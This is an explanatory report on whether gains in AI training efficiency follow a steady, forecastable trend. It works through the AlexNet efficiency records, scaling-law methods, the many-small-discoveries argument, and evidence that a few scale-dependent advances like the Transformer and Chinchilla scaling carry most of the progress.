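# Is algorithmic progress in AI steady enough to forecast with a trend line?

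## What algorithmic progress is and how a trend line is fitted to it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of capability. Some of it comes from better algorithms in the narrow sense, such as a new network architecture, and some from better training data or changes to the training procedure. A 2026 essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, instead calls this "software progress", on the grounds that better data probably accounts for most of it.

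To estimate what a training run of a given size could produce in four years, forecasters must predict how much more efficient training will be by then, without knowing what researchers will discover in the meantime. They usually extend a trend. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5x for cheaper hardware, 2.5x for growing investment and 3x for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25x, which they round down to 10x a year, or a factor of ten billion over a decade. They warn that each factor is uncertain. But their calculation treats algorithms like hardware, even though the hardware trend has six decades of data behind it and the algorithmic trend has about ten years.

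*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no additional hardware. They did so in about half of the simulations. Learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

### The same capability for a third of the compute

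Suppose a developer trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps), and the model reaches a certain score on a broad set of tests. A year later, another team reaches the same score with 10²⁴ FLOP. The same capability now takes a third as much compute, so algorithmic progress over the year was 3x.

The saving can also be expressed as how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this the compute-equivalent gain. To measure it, researchers train one model with compute C by the old method and another with the same compute and the innovation. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to reach the second model's higher performance. The gain is C′/C. If the second team in the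 example spent the full 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the old method would need 9 × 10²⁴ to match its model, a gain of 3.

That figure of 9 × 10²⁴ is the run's effective compute, which is its physical training compute multiplied by all the compute-equivalent gains accumulated since a reference date. OpenAI has compared this to adjusting money for inflation, because researchers could do more with a given amount of compute in 2019 than in 2012.

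The example assumes that the gain is 3 whether it is measured at 10²⁴ FLOP or at three times that. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, the innovation then shifts the whole curve to the left without changing its slope. Some important innovations did change the slope, and their gains mean little without the amount of compute at which they were measured. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the related problem that the extra compute 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance may differ from the compute 2024 algorithms save in matching 2020 performance. People often treat the two as one number, and there is little experimental evidence on how much they differ.

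### Why forecasters work with logarithms

Efficiency gains multiply, so a 3x improvement followed by a 2x improvement makes 6x. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, because ln 3 + ln 2 = 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79 = ln 6. In this report, log-efficiency is the natural logarithm of accumulated efficiency, and the trend rate is its average yearly increase. Equal percentage improvements are equal steps in log-efficiency, so progress at a constant yearly factor is a straight line.

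Addition is correct only if each gain is measured on top of the methods already in use. Two innovations that remove the same waste will together give less than the product of their separate gains. Hernandez and Brown (2020) cautioned in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

Their study supplies a small data set on which to see all this at work. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, asked how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained later networks, mostly from open-source code, and stopped the count once each one reached AlexNet's accuracy. These are the successive records, in teraflop/s-days (a trillion operations a second, kept up for a day):

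| Network | Date | Training compute | Gain over AlexNet | Log-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1x | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3x | 1.46 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11x | 2.40 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21x | 3.04 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25x | 3.22 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44x | 3.78 |

An ordinary least-squares line through the six values of log-efficiency rises by about 0.53 a year. Since e^0.53 is 1.7, that is a trend rate of 1.7x a year.

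Researchers quote the same rate in several units. If compute needs fall by a factor of r each year, they halve every 12 × ln 2 / ln r months. The halving time is about 7.6 months at 3x a year, a year at 2x, and about three and a half months at 10x. Conversely, a halving time of h months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so eight months corresponds to 2.8x. The AlexNet line has a halving time of just under 16 months, which agrees with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown reported.

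Small differences in the rate grow quickly. Over four years 2x a year makes 16x, 3x makes 81x and 10x makes 10,000x.

### Two ways to fit the line

The simpler method, used in the AlexNet study, is to choose a level of capability, find the least compute anyone has used to reach it by each date, and fit a line to the logarithm of those records. This requires few assumptions about how compute produces capability, but it needs models that reach nearly the same level at different dates and whose training compute is known. There are seldom many of these.

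The result can also depend on choices that look minor. AlexNet got to within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown calculated that stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44x to 30x. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* also cites a case in image classification where moving the capability threshold changed the halving time by a factor of ten. But when Hernandez and Brown repeated their analysis at the accuracy of a stronger network, ResNet-50, they got a similar halving time of 17 months.

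The other method uses a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, and adds time to it. Erdil and Besiroglu introduced it for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied it to text. Their starting point was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D the amount of training data. E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar year Y even when the physical ones stay fixed:

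N_eff = N × exp(g_N (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(g_D (Y − Y₀))

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, g_N + g_D. The compute needed for a given level of performance therefore halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years. If efficiency in parameters and efficiency in data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months. The equation applies to every model in the data set, strong or weak, so it needs no performance threshold and can use far more data. Ho and colleagues fitted it to about 230 language models.

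A newer variant starts from test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score C for each model, an approach Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper sets C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute. It estimates k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, then uses that value to calculate b for every other model and measure how fast b rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k), so a rise of k ln 3 means a threefold fall.

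The time-term method is poorly suited to testing whether progress is steady, because its equation assumes a smooth exponential. A fit returns one average rate for the whole period even if half the progress came in a single month, and a good fit across hundreds of models is only weak evidence against such a jump. The equation also assumes that every laboratory has the same algorithms on the same date, which the Epoch AI essay, whose writer worked on one of these studies, concedes is clearly false. The record-tracking method does leave jumps visible.

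### Which efficiency, and whose

Both methods measure training efficiency. Inference, which means running a finished model, can also become more efficient, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a reduction in either kind of compute as a gain. In image classification, training and inference efficiency improved together. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times less inference compute after five years, which means inference efficiency doubled every 15 months.

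The distinction matters more for language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares three widely quoted rates with halving times between six and eight months. Two of them concern training and one concerns inference, so their similarity doesn't confirm a single rate of progress. The essay attributes the inference gains mostly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Newer systems also reach better answers by computing for longer before they reply, so capability can rise with no change in training compute. The rate a forecaster needs depends on the question. In Tadepalli's model, for instance, the relevant compute is the inference compute that runs the automated researchers.

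Algorithmic progress by the leading developers is also distinct from catch-up progress by those who follow. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025, defines catch-up progress as how soon others can reach a capability with less compute once someone has reached it with a given amount. Measuring this requires only release dates, test scores and compute estimates for existing models. Progress at the frontier is how much algorithmic improvements raise the best attainable capability for a given growth in compute. To measure it, researchers extrapolate scaling laws to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach a level that nobody had reached with them.

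The two rates can differ widely because followers can distil the leader's model and already know that its capabilities are achievable. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of the training compute. According to the Epoch AI essay, such a gain does not help the leader. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to copy it but does not improve the next run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

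A record that starts with AlexNet also errs in the other direction. It leaves out the progress AlexNet itself represented, because no earlier system had reached its accuracy with any amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown thought such first-time achievements probably make up most algorithmic progress.

Catch-up matters to regulators. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that rules tied to a compute threshold weaken as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, and that developers could eventually train such a model on small clusters that nobody monitors. Forecasting what the largest laboratories will be able to do requires the frontier rate instead.

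### Three meanings of "steady"

People who call algorithmic progress steady may mean that its average rate is constant, that it stays close to the trend line from year to year, or that it will continue at the same rate. The AlexNet records help distinguish these meanings.

A constant average rate means that different stretches of the record have similar slopes. Any rising series has an average slope, so having one is not evidence that the rate is constant. Efficiency grew by about 1.9x a year from AlexNet to GoogLeNet and by about 1.6x a year from GoogLeNet to EfficientNet. Those rates are close, given how few points there are.

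Small deviations are another matter, and here the answer depends on when one looks. All six records lie within a factor of about 1.3 of the fitted line. But no network in the table improved on GoogLeNet for two and a half years, and then two did so within eleven weeks. Just before MobileNet appeared, the fitted line stood at a gain of 14x and the best measured network was still at 4.3x. A forecaster checked on that day would have been wrong by a factor of more than three, with the long-run rate exactly right. (Hernandez and Brown tested a limited set of networks, so some of the gap may come from records they missed.)

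A series can have a constant average growth rate and still be very uneven. If each year brought either no gain or a 9x gain, with equal chances, log-efficiency would grow as fast on average as it would at a steady 3x a year. The central forecast for four years would be 81x in both cases, but the actual gain in the uneven case could range from 1x to 6,561x.

A forecast relies most on the trend persisting, which is also what past data bear on least directly. OpenAI declined to speculate about whether the AlexNet trend would continue. In its summary of the 2024 language-model study, Epoch AI said it was unclear whether progress would continue at similar rates, and that this depended on the growth of investment and on how far AI can take over the work of human researchers. A close fit to past data helps a forecast only if whatever produced the trend continues. Researchers disagree about whether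 that was a large supply of separate discoveries, a few exceptional ones, or the growth of compute and research effort.

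## The case that many random discoveries add up to a steady rate

Forecasters who extend the trend line usually picture algorithmic progress as the sum of many separate discoveries. Nobody knows which idea will work next, but a field that produces enough ideas each year should improve at a roughly steady rate, much as an insurer can predict its total claims without knowing whose house will burn down.

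Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that individual discoveries "seem random" and some obstacle always looks insurmountable, yet the long-run trend is a straight line on a graph. He put its slope at half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2x, which compounds to 100x over four years.

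His forecast was less precise than this suggests. He expected between one and three orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress over GPT-4 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of two. Over his four-year period, that is 1.8x to 5.6x a year. The past progress he described was also uneven. He estimated that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 brought one to two orders of magnitude, but he thought GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, so most of the gain must have come after GPT-3.

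Aschenbrenner conceded that gains get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He still expected the trend to hold because AI companies were rapidly increasing their spending on the search, and a 3x saving would be worth tens of billions of dollars to them. By the same reasoning, progress should slow when spending can no longer grow so fast, and he expected it to slow after the early 2030s.

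In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds ideas, "large and small", that shift the curve relating training cost to performance. By his account, many bring a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2x, some bring about 2x, and occasionally one brings about 10x. On a natural log scale these gains are 0.18, 0.69 and 2.3, so one 10x idea contributes as much as nearly thirteen 1.2x ideas.

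Amodei used the trend to judge DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of about $6 million. He guessed that costs were falling by about 4x a year, so he expected a new model to match year-old American ones for a quarter to a third of the cost. He judged V3 to be about 2x behind those models on the curve, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal, and he thought the real saving was probably smaller. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, also compared the model with a long trend in which compute needs had halved about every eight months for 12 years. Those 18 halvings amount to a 262,000-fold reduction.

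If they were right, an event that helped to knock 17% off Nvidia's share price was close to the trend line. But it's a loose test. Amodei did not give the exact cost of Anthropic's own model, the 2x was his guess, and he was defending export controls that DeepSeek's success had called into question. Nor did he think the rate had been constant. He contrasted his 4x with the 1.68x a year of the AlexNet study, and thought progress had probably sped up significantly since then. (Part of the difference is one of definition, since his figure also allows for hardware and for running models more efficiently on it.)

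Both men also left some of the largest changes out of the trend line, which makes it look smoother. Aschenbrenner counted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as "unhobbling", separate from algorithmic efficiency. Yet by his account, raters liked a small model trained this way as much as a model more than 100 times larger without the training. Amodei put changes of paradigm, such as training models to reason step by step, in a separate category.

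### Why random gains average out

Suppose researchers make N discoveries in an average year, at random times, and each adds an amount x to log-efficiency. Writing E[ ] for an average, the expected total for the year is

mean = N · E[x]

The actual total varies for two reasons. Discoveries differ in size, which contributes N · Var(x) to the variance. Their number also differs from year to year. If they arrive independently at a constant average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, N. Each extra or missing discovery moves the total by E[x] on average, so the varying count contributes N · E[x]². Since Var(x) = E[x²] − E[x]², the two contributions add up to

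variance = N · E[x²]

standard deviation = √(N · E[x²])

Average total progress grows in proportion to the number of discoveries, N, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √N. With four times as many discoveries of the same kind, average progress is four times as large and the standard deviation only doubles.

Both fields in the table improve by 3x a year on average, one through fifty small discoveries and the other through five that are each ten times larger.

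| | Fifty discoveries a year | Five discoveries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average log gain, E[x] | 0.022 (about 2%) | 0.22 (about 25%) |
| Spread (standard deviation) of log gains | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Mean yearly total | 1.1 (3x) | 1.1 (3x) |
| E[x²] | 0.03² + 0.022² = 0.00138 | 0.30² + 0.22² = 0.138 |
| Standard deviation of yearly total | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| One-sigma range for a year | 2.3x to 3.9x | 1.3x to 6.9x |

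If the totals follow a bell curve, about two years in three will fall inside the one-sigma range, though this approximation is rougher with only five discoveries. A forecaster who assumes 3x will rarely be badly wrong about the first field. In the second, progress within that range can vary from almost none to more than twice the expected factor.

Averaging over several years also reduces the variation. Over nine years, the standard deviation of the average yearly rate is a third of its one-year value, because √9 = 3. The five-discovery field would then average between 2.3x and 4.0x a year, about the same range as a single year in the fifty-discovery field. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right that the long-run trend is predictable even if single years are not.

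Fifty small discoveries a year would produce a two-sigma range of about 28x to 230x over four years, much narrower than his range of 10x to 1,000x for 2027. He was also accounting for a data shortage. Developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he thought this could either stall progress or push them into methods with much larger gains.

### Is AI research made of small steps?

The calculation doesn't show which of the two fields AI resembles. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that AI research is not unusually "lumpy", meaning that its value is not unusually concentrated in a few large advances. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he cited the general literature on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that studies the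 future of AI, he gave the example of locomotives. A graph of the best locomotive's performance at each date since about 1800 has jumps, but the largest ones are a small part of the total gain. He added that a big idea usually needs many small matching ones before it works well, which spreads out its benefits over time.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that nations grow more steadily than firms because a single innovation can transform one company's product but makes much less difference to a whole country. By the same √N effect, the field as a whole should progress more steadily than any one laboratory. Aschenbrenner expected laboratories to diverge as they stopped publishing their methods, because each would then rely more on its own discoveries.

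Hanson proposed using citations to test whether machine learning is an exception. If a few papers contribute most of the progress in a field, they should also collect an unusually large share of its citations. He cited an article in *Science* in which each paper's citations were divided by the average for its discipline and year. Most disciplines then fell on the same curve, close to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit the curve too, and said a clear deviation could change his mind.

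Citations are a weak substitute for measurements of compute saved. Hanson acknowledged that they might depend only on how a paper ranks within its field, so a field with a few enormous advances would have the same citation curve as a field without any. He suggested data on the value of patents as a better test. Even if AI's citation curve matched those of other sciences exactly, that would show only that progress in AI is about as uneven as in other sciences, which may be too uneven for a reliable one-year forecast.

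AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without studying human games, was a prominent counterexample in Hanson's long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson accepted that it was a large advance but compared it to one big earthquake, which should not much change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen. Two such advances in a row would have impressed him more.

A reader's comment under Hanson's post gives a rare breakdown of a year's gains, for a program that played Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program gained about 400 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. Most of the changes were small, as Hanson would expect, but the two largest made up about 40% of the gain.

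Hanson mainly argued against the idea that one project could suddenly outrun everyone else. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), he again called this unlikely because innovation rarely comes in such large lumps. Progress could be smooth enough to rule out such a sudden lead and still vary a good deal from year to year. Knowing that progress comes in small steps also does little to help predict how soon a field will reach a given goal. In the 2019 interview, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, while Aschenbrenner found it plausible by 2027.

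### The record in image recognition

Image recognition has a long public record. Hernandez and Brown credited the 44x gain between 2012 and 2019 to five sources: sparser connections, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network), residual connections (which let signals skip layers), automated searches for better architectures, and better-chosen model sizes. They reported that most researchers found the gains surprisingly large and regular.

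The models saved computation in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the training data than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times more computation. The first ShuffleNet needed only 3.8 times fewer passes, but each took 5.5 times less computation. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes, and each took half the computation. Neither the number of passes nor the computation per pass fell steadily, but total computation fell more regularly, as one would expect if researchers had several independent ways to save compute. Some of that regularity is automatic, however, because each new record must beat the last.

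Hernandez and Brown also described a longer series from mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation that businesses use for planning. With hardware held fixed, the leading commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. They attributed part of the trend's smoothness to combining results from the benchmark's 1,892 problems. They also warned that the head of one of the software companies had designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show progress.

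People draw trend lines through fields that have trends, so such fields are not a random sample. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* cites Sherry and Thompson (2021), who surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found that about half of the algorithm families they studied had improved little or not at all. Rates also differ within AI. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for a given quality of machine translation fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months instead of every 16.

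Erdil and Besiroglu's later paper, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, also estimated faster progress on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test. They found that compute needs halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of 2.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months (8x to 1.4x a year). They gave two reasons for the faster estimate. AlexNet's accuracy is a low bar, so progress towards it understates what newer methods can do at higher accuracies. Their data also included gains from better software libraries, which Hernandez and Brown's retraining probably missed.

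Aschenbrenner presented this work as the best data for his straight line, but its time-term method assumes a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate each year separately, but they had too few models, most of them from the later years. They warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant. Aschenbrenner also rounded up generously to half an order of magnitude a year. Halving every nine months gives 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 40x over four years instead of 100x.

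The AlexNet records are the more direct evidence of steadiness in image recognition, but they contain only five improvements in seven years. Hernandez and Brown took some encouragement from Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore proposed it after only six doublings, about as many as Hernandez and Brown's series contains. But Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and other trends that looked as good after six doublings may have stopped.

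### What else could smooth progress

The formula treats each discovery as a separate stroke of luck. Research has features that could make the total steadier than that.

Several teams often pursue the same idea, so its discovery does not depend on any one of them. Suppose one team would need three years on average, with the same chance of success every month. If three such teams work independently, the first success comes after one year on average, and the uncertainty about the date also shrinks to a third. Amodei expected American companies to match DeepSeek's savings soon without copying DeepSeek, because they were making the usual cost reductions themselves. The drawback is that the teams duplicate each other's work.

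Companies also move money and people from ideas that fail to ideas that might work. A failure in one area then makes success elsewhere more likely, so total progress varies less from year to year than it would if every project had a fixed budget. Aschenbrenner used this reasoning when he discussed the shortage of training text. He argued that few people had tried hard to make models learn more from less data because the simple approach had worked so well, and he expected labs to spend billions of dollars on the problem once the shortage held them back.

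Finally, outsiders measure finished models, and each release may combine many gains. DeepSeek-V3, for example, managed the key-value cache better, a store of intermediate results that the model reuses as it generates text. It also made greater use of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. If a release combines twenty small gains, good and bad luck largely cancel out. Bundling evens out the size of the steps but not their timing, because measured efficiency stays flat between releases and then jumps. It also makes Hanson's claim harder to check, because a 3x improvement between two models could come from thirty ideas or from one.

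### What the averaging requires

The square-root rule holds only if discoveries are independent, and they may not be if many depend on the same architecture, chips or data supply. If the fifty small gains in the first example had a correlation of just 0.1, the variance would increase by N² × 0.1 × Var(x), or 2,500 × 0.1 × 0.0009 = 0.225. The standard deviation would rise from 0.26 to 0.54, and the one-sigma range would widen from 2.3x–3.9x to 1.7x–5.2x. More discoveries would not shrink this added spread relative to the mean, because the new term and the square of the mean both grow with N².

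The arrival rate and typical size of discoveries must also stay the same, because averaging reduces the noise around a trend but doesn't prevent the underlying rate from changing. If the average log gain per discovery fell by a third, researchers would need 50% more discoveries to keep up the old pace. Aschenbrenner relied on growing investment to supply them, so the trend depends on research budgets as well as on averaging.

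The argument also requires gains to add on the log scale, which means that they multiply, and the image-recognition record gives reason to doubt that they always do. Hernandez and Brown credited sparsity with at least the 4.3x gain that came with GoogLeNet. They also cited a finding that batch normalisation reduced the training computation for another network by 14x. Multiplying these two gains gives about 60x, more than the 44x total from all five sources. The comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different networks and accuracy levels, but a forecaster who multiplied the published gains would have overestimated progress.

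The last condition is that the variance of the gains is finite and, in practice, small. Amodei gave three sizes of discovery but did not say how often each occurs, so suppose the field finds five 1.2x ideas a year, one 2x idea every two years and one 10x idea every ten years. The average rate is 4.4x a year, close to his guess of 4x. The standard deviation of log-efficiency is 0.97 a year, which is more than in the five-discovery example. The 10x ideas contribute only 15% of the average progress but 57% of the variance. If the sizes have a heavy tail, so that even larger and rarer discoveries make up much of the total, the variance may be infinite, in which case the square-root rule no longer applies.

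## The case that a few large advances carry most of the progress

A past average is a poor guide when a few events make up most of the total. An insurer whose costs come mainly from rare hurricanes cannot set its premiums from ten years of claims, however many small claims it also pays. If one or two discoveries produced most of the efficiency gained since 2012, a trend line through those years mainly reflects how often such discoveries happened to occur, and one or two events are too few to estimate that frequency well.

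The obvious candidate is the Transformer, a network design introduced by Google researchers in 2017 and now used in nearly all large language models. Ho and colleagues estimated its contribution by comparing the 103 Transformers in their data set with 127 other models, mostly older recurrent networks. They put its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2x, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. On a log scale, that is about a fifth of all the progress they measured over nine years, with a range of 12% to 39%. They also saw no clear sign of the slowdown after 2017 that one might expect if the Transformer had been a one-time gain.

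Later experiments suggest a much larger share. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They then tried to account for that total using the gains from individual innovations.

### Taking a modern model apart

Their first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it gets. They swapped single components of a very small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, for older versions. For each variant, they retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model, and measured the compute needed to reach the same prediction error.

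| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation (the function each unit applies to its input) | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Rotary position encoding (how the model marks word order) | Sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| Rescaling signals before each block | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87x |
| RMSNorm (a simpler way to rescale signals) | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05x |
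| AdamW optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | Plain gradient descent | 1.67x or 1.87x |

None of these changes reached 2x, though the paper gives two different figures for the optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that the papers introducing an improvement usually reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

The gains also did not multiply when combined. When the researchers reverted four components at once to approximate the original 2017 Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gave a difference of about 3.5x, but the measured difference was 1.33x. They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the recurrent design that dominated language modelling before 2017, which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x, but the modern model was 7.9x more efficient.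 Another passage in the paper gives 16.7x and 6.3x for the same comparison, so the exact values are uncertain, but multiplication overestimates the total by a factor of about 2.7 in both.

They attribute this to components developing together. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines exaggerates how much engines alone have improved. The image-recognition record shows signs of the same problem.

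Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies: 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for tokenisers, which split text into the pieces a model reads. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives about 76x, and Ho and colleagues' total is 290 times larger.

### A gain that grows with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached with compute C:

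L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the error assumed to remain in any model. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

The LSTM's exponent is smaller than those of the two Transformers, so their advantage over it grows with compute. Training an LSTM with ten times the compute shrinks the removable part of its loss by a factor of 10^0.067, or 1.17. A modern Transformer achieves the same reduction with 10^(0.067/0.093) = 5.3 times the compute. Its advantage therefore grows by a factor of 10/5.3 = 1.9 with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, and a gain of 6x or 8x in a tiny experiment becomes a gain of hundreds of times at the frontier. The two Transformers had almost the same exponent, so the refinements made since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

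The gap grows even faster when measured from the Transformer's compute. When that rises tenfold, an LSTM's compute must rise by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067) = 24 to keep up, so the gap widens by 2.4x. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* warned that these two ways of measuring a gain could differ. Over six tenfold steps, the two results here differ by more than a factor of four.

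A second innovation also gained value with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers use extra compute mostly to enlarge their models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times more compute would train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times more data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that data should grow about as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this change from DeepMind's published equation rather than testing it. They estimate that switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023.

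At that scale, they reconstruct the progress since 2012 as follows:

| Source of gain | Gain | Log gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7x | 1.31 | 16% |
| Scale-independent innovations | 2.6x | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 8.1 | 100% |

Two advances thus supply 88% of the log gain. The total gain, about 2.1x a year, is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Data selection or many small, untested innovations might explain the difference. The paper's abstract gives a different total, 6,930x, but it also attributes close to 90% of the log gain to scale-dependent innovations.

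If this is right, efficiency can appear to improve after discoveries have stopped. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the Transformer is N times more efficient than the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025, and that nobody improves any algorithm in between. Ho and colleagues' method would then measure another 10x of algorithmic progress, all of it due to the original invention of the Transformer. Efficiency would rise every year relative to an LSTM, even though it would stay the same relative to the 2018 Transformer.

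A smooth line is therefore weak evidence for a large supply of discoveries. One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that Ho and colleagues had data on many models of different sizes and dates after 2018, so the fit should have shown no progress if later models had been no better for the same compute. This is correct in principle, but as the commenter acknowledged, newer models also tended to use more compute, which makes the effects of date and compute hard to separate.

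Developers with little compute gained much less. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32x hardware gain expected from Moore's law over the same period.

### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extending a fitted curve by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this extrapolation heroic. Its writer, Anson Ho, was also the lead author of the 2024 estimate that the experiments called into question, but he accepts that scale dependence probably explains a good part of it.

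Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation matters by changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. If the altered curve still has to pass through the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485x to 35,860x. Without that constraint, it ranges from 17x to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent advances accounted for most of the gain in every variant, so this finding is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

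The comparison still depends on the LSTMs having been trained well. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent, which would shrink the largest entry in their table. They note that researchers long believed plain gradient descent trained Transformers poorly, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

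One extrapolated gain is also in tension with the historical record. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, cites a gain of 91x at the compute used for the first Transformer in 2017, a figure extrapolated in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. That is about four years of progress at 3x a year, and twice the upper end of Ho and colleagues' interval for the Transformer. Either the extrapolation is too generous, or the statistical fit, which assumed a constant rate, smoothed out a very large jump.

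The experiments also leave out much of what developers have improved. Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, relying instead on a finding that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The study behind that finding claimed a 10x efficiency gain for its own new dataset. The experiments also exclude post-training, which includes learning from human ratings and training models to reason. Epoch AI credits better data partly because models improved during the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent innovations cannot easily explain that improvement, because their gains grow only when compute does.

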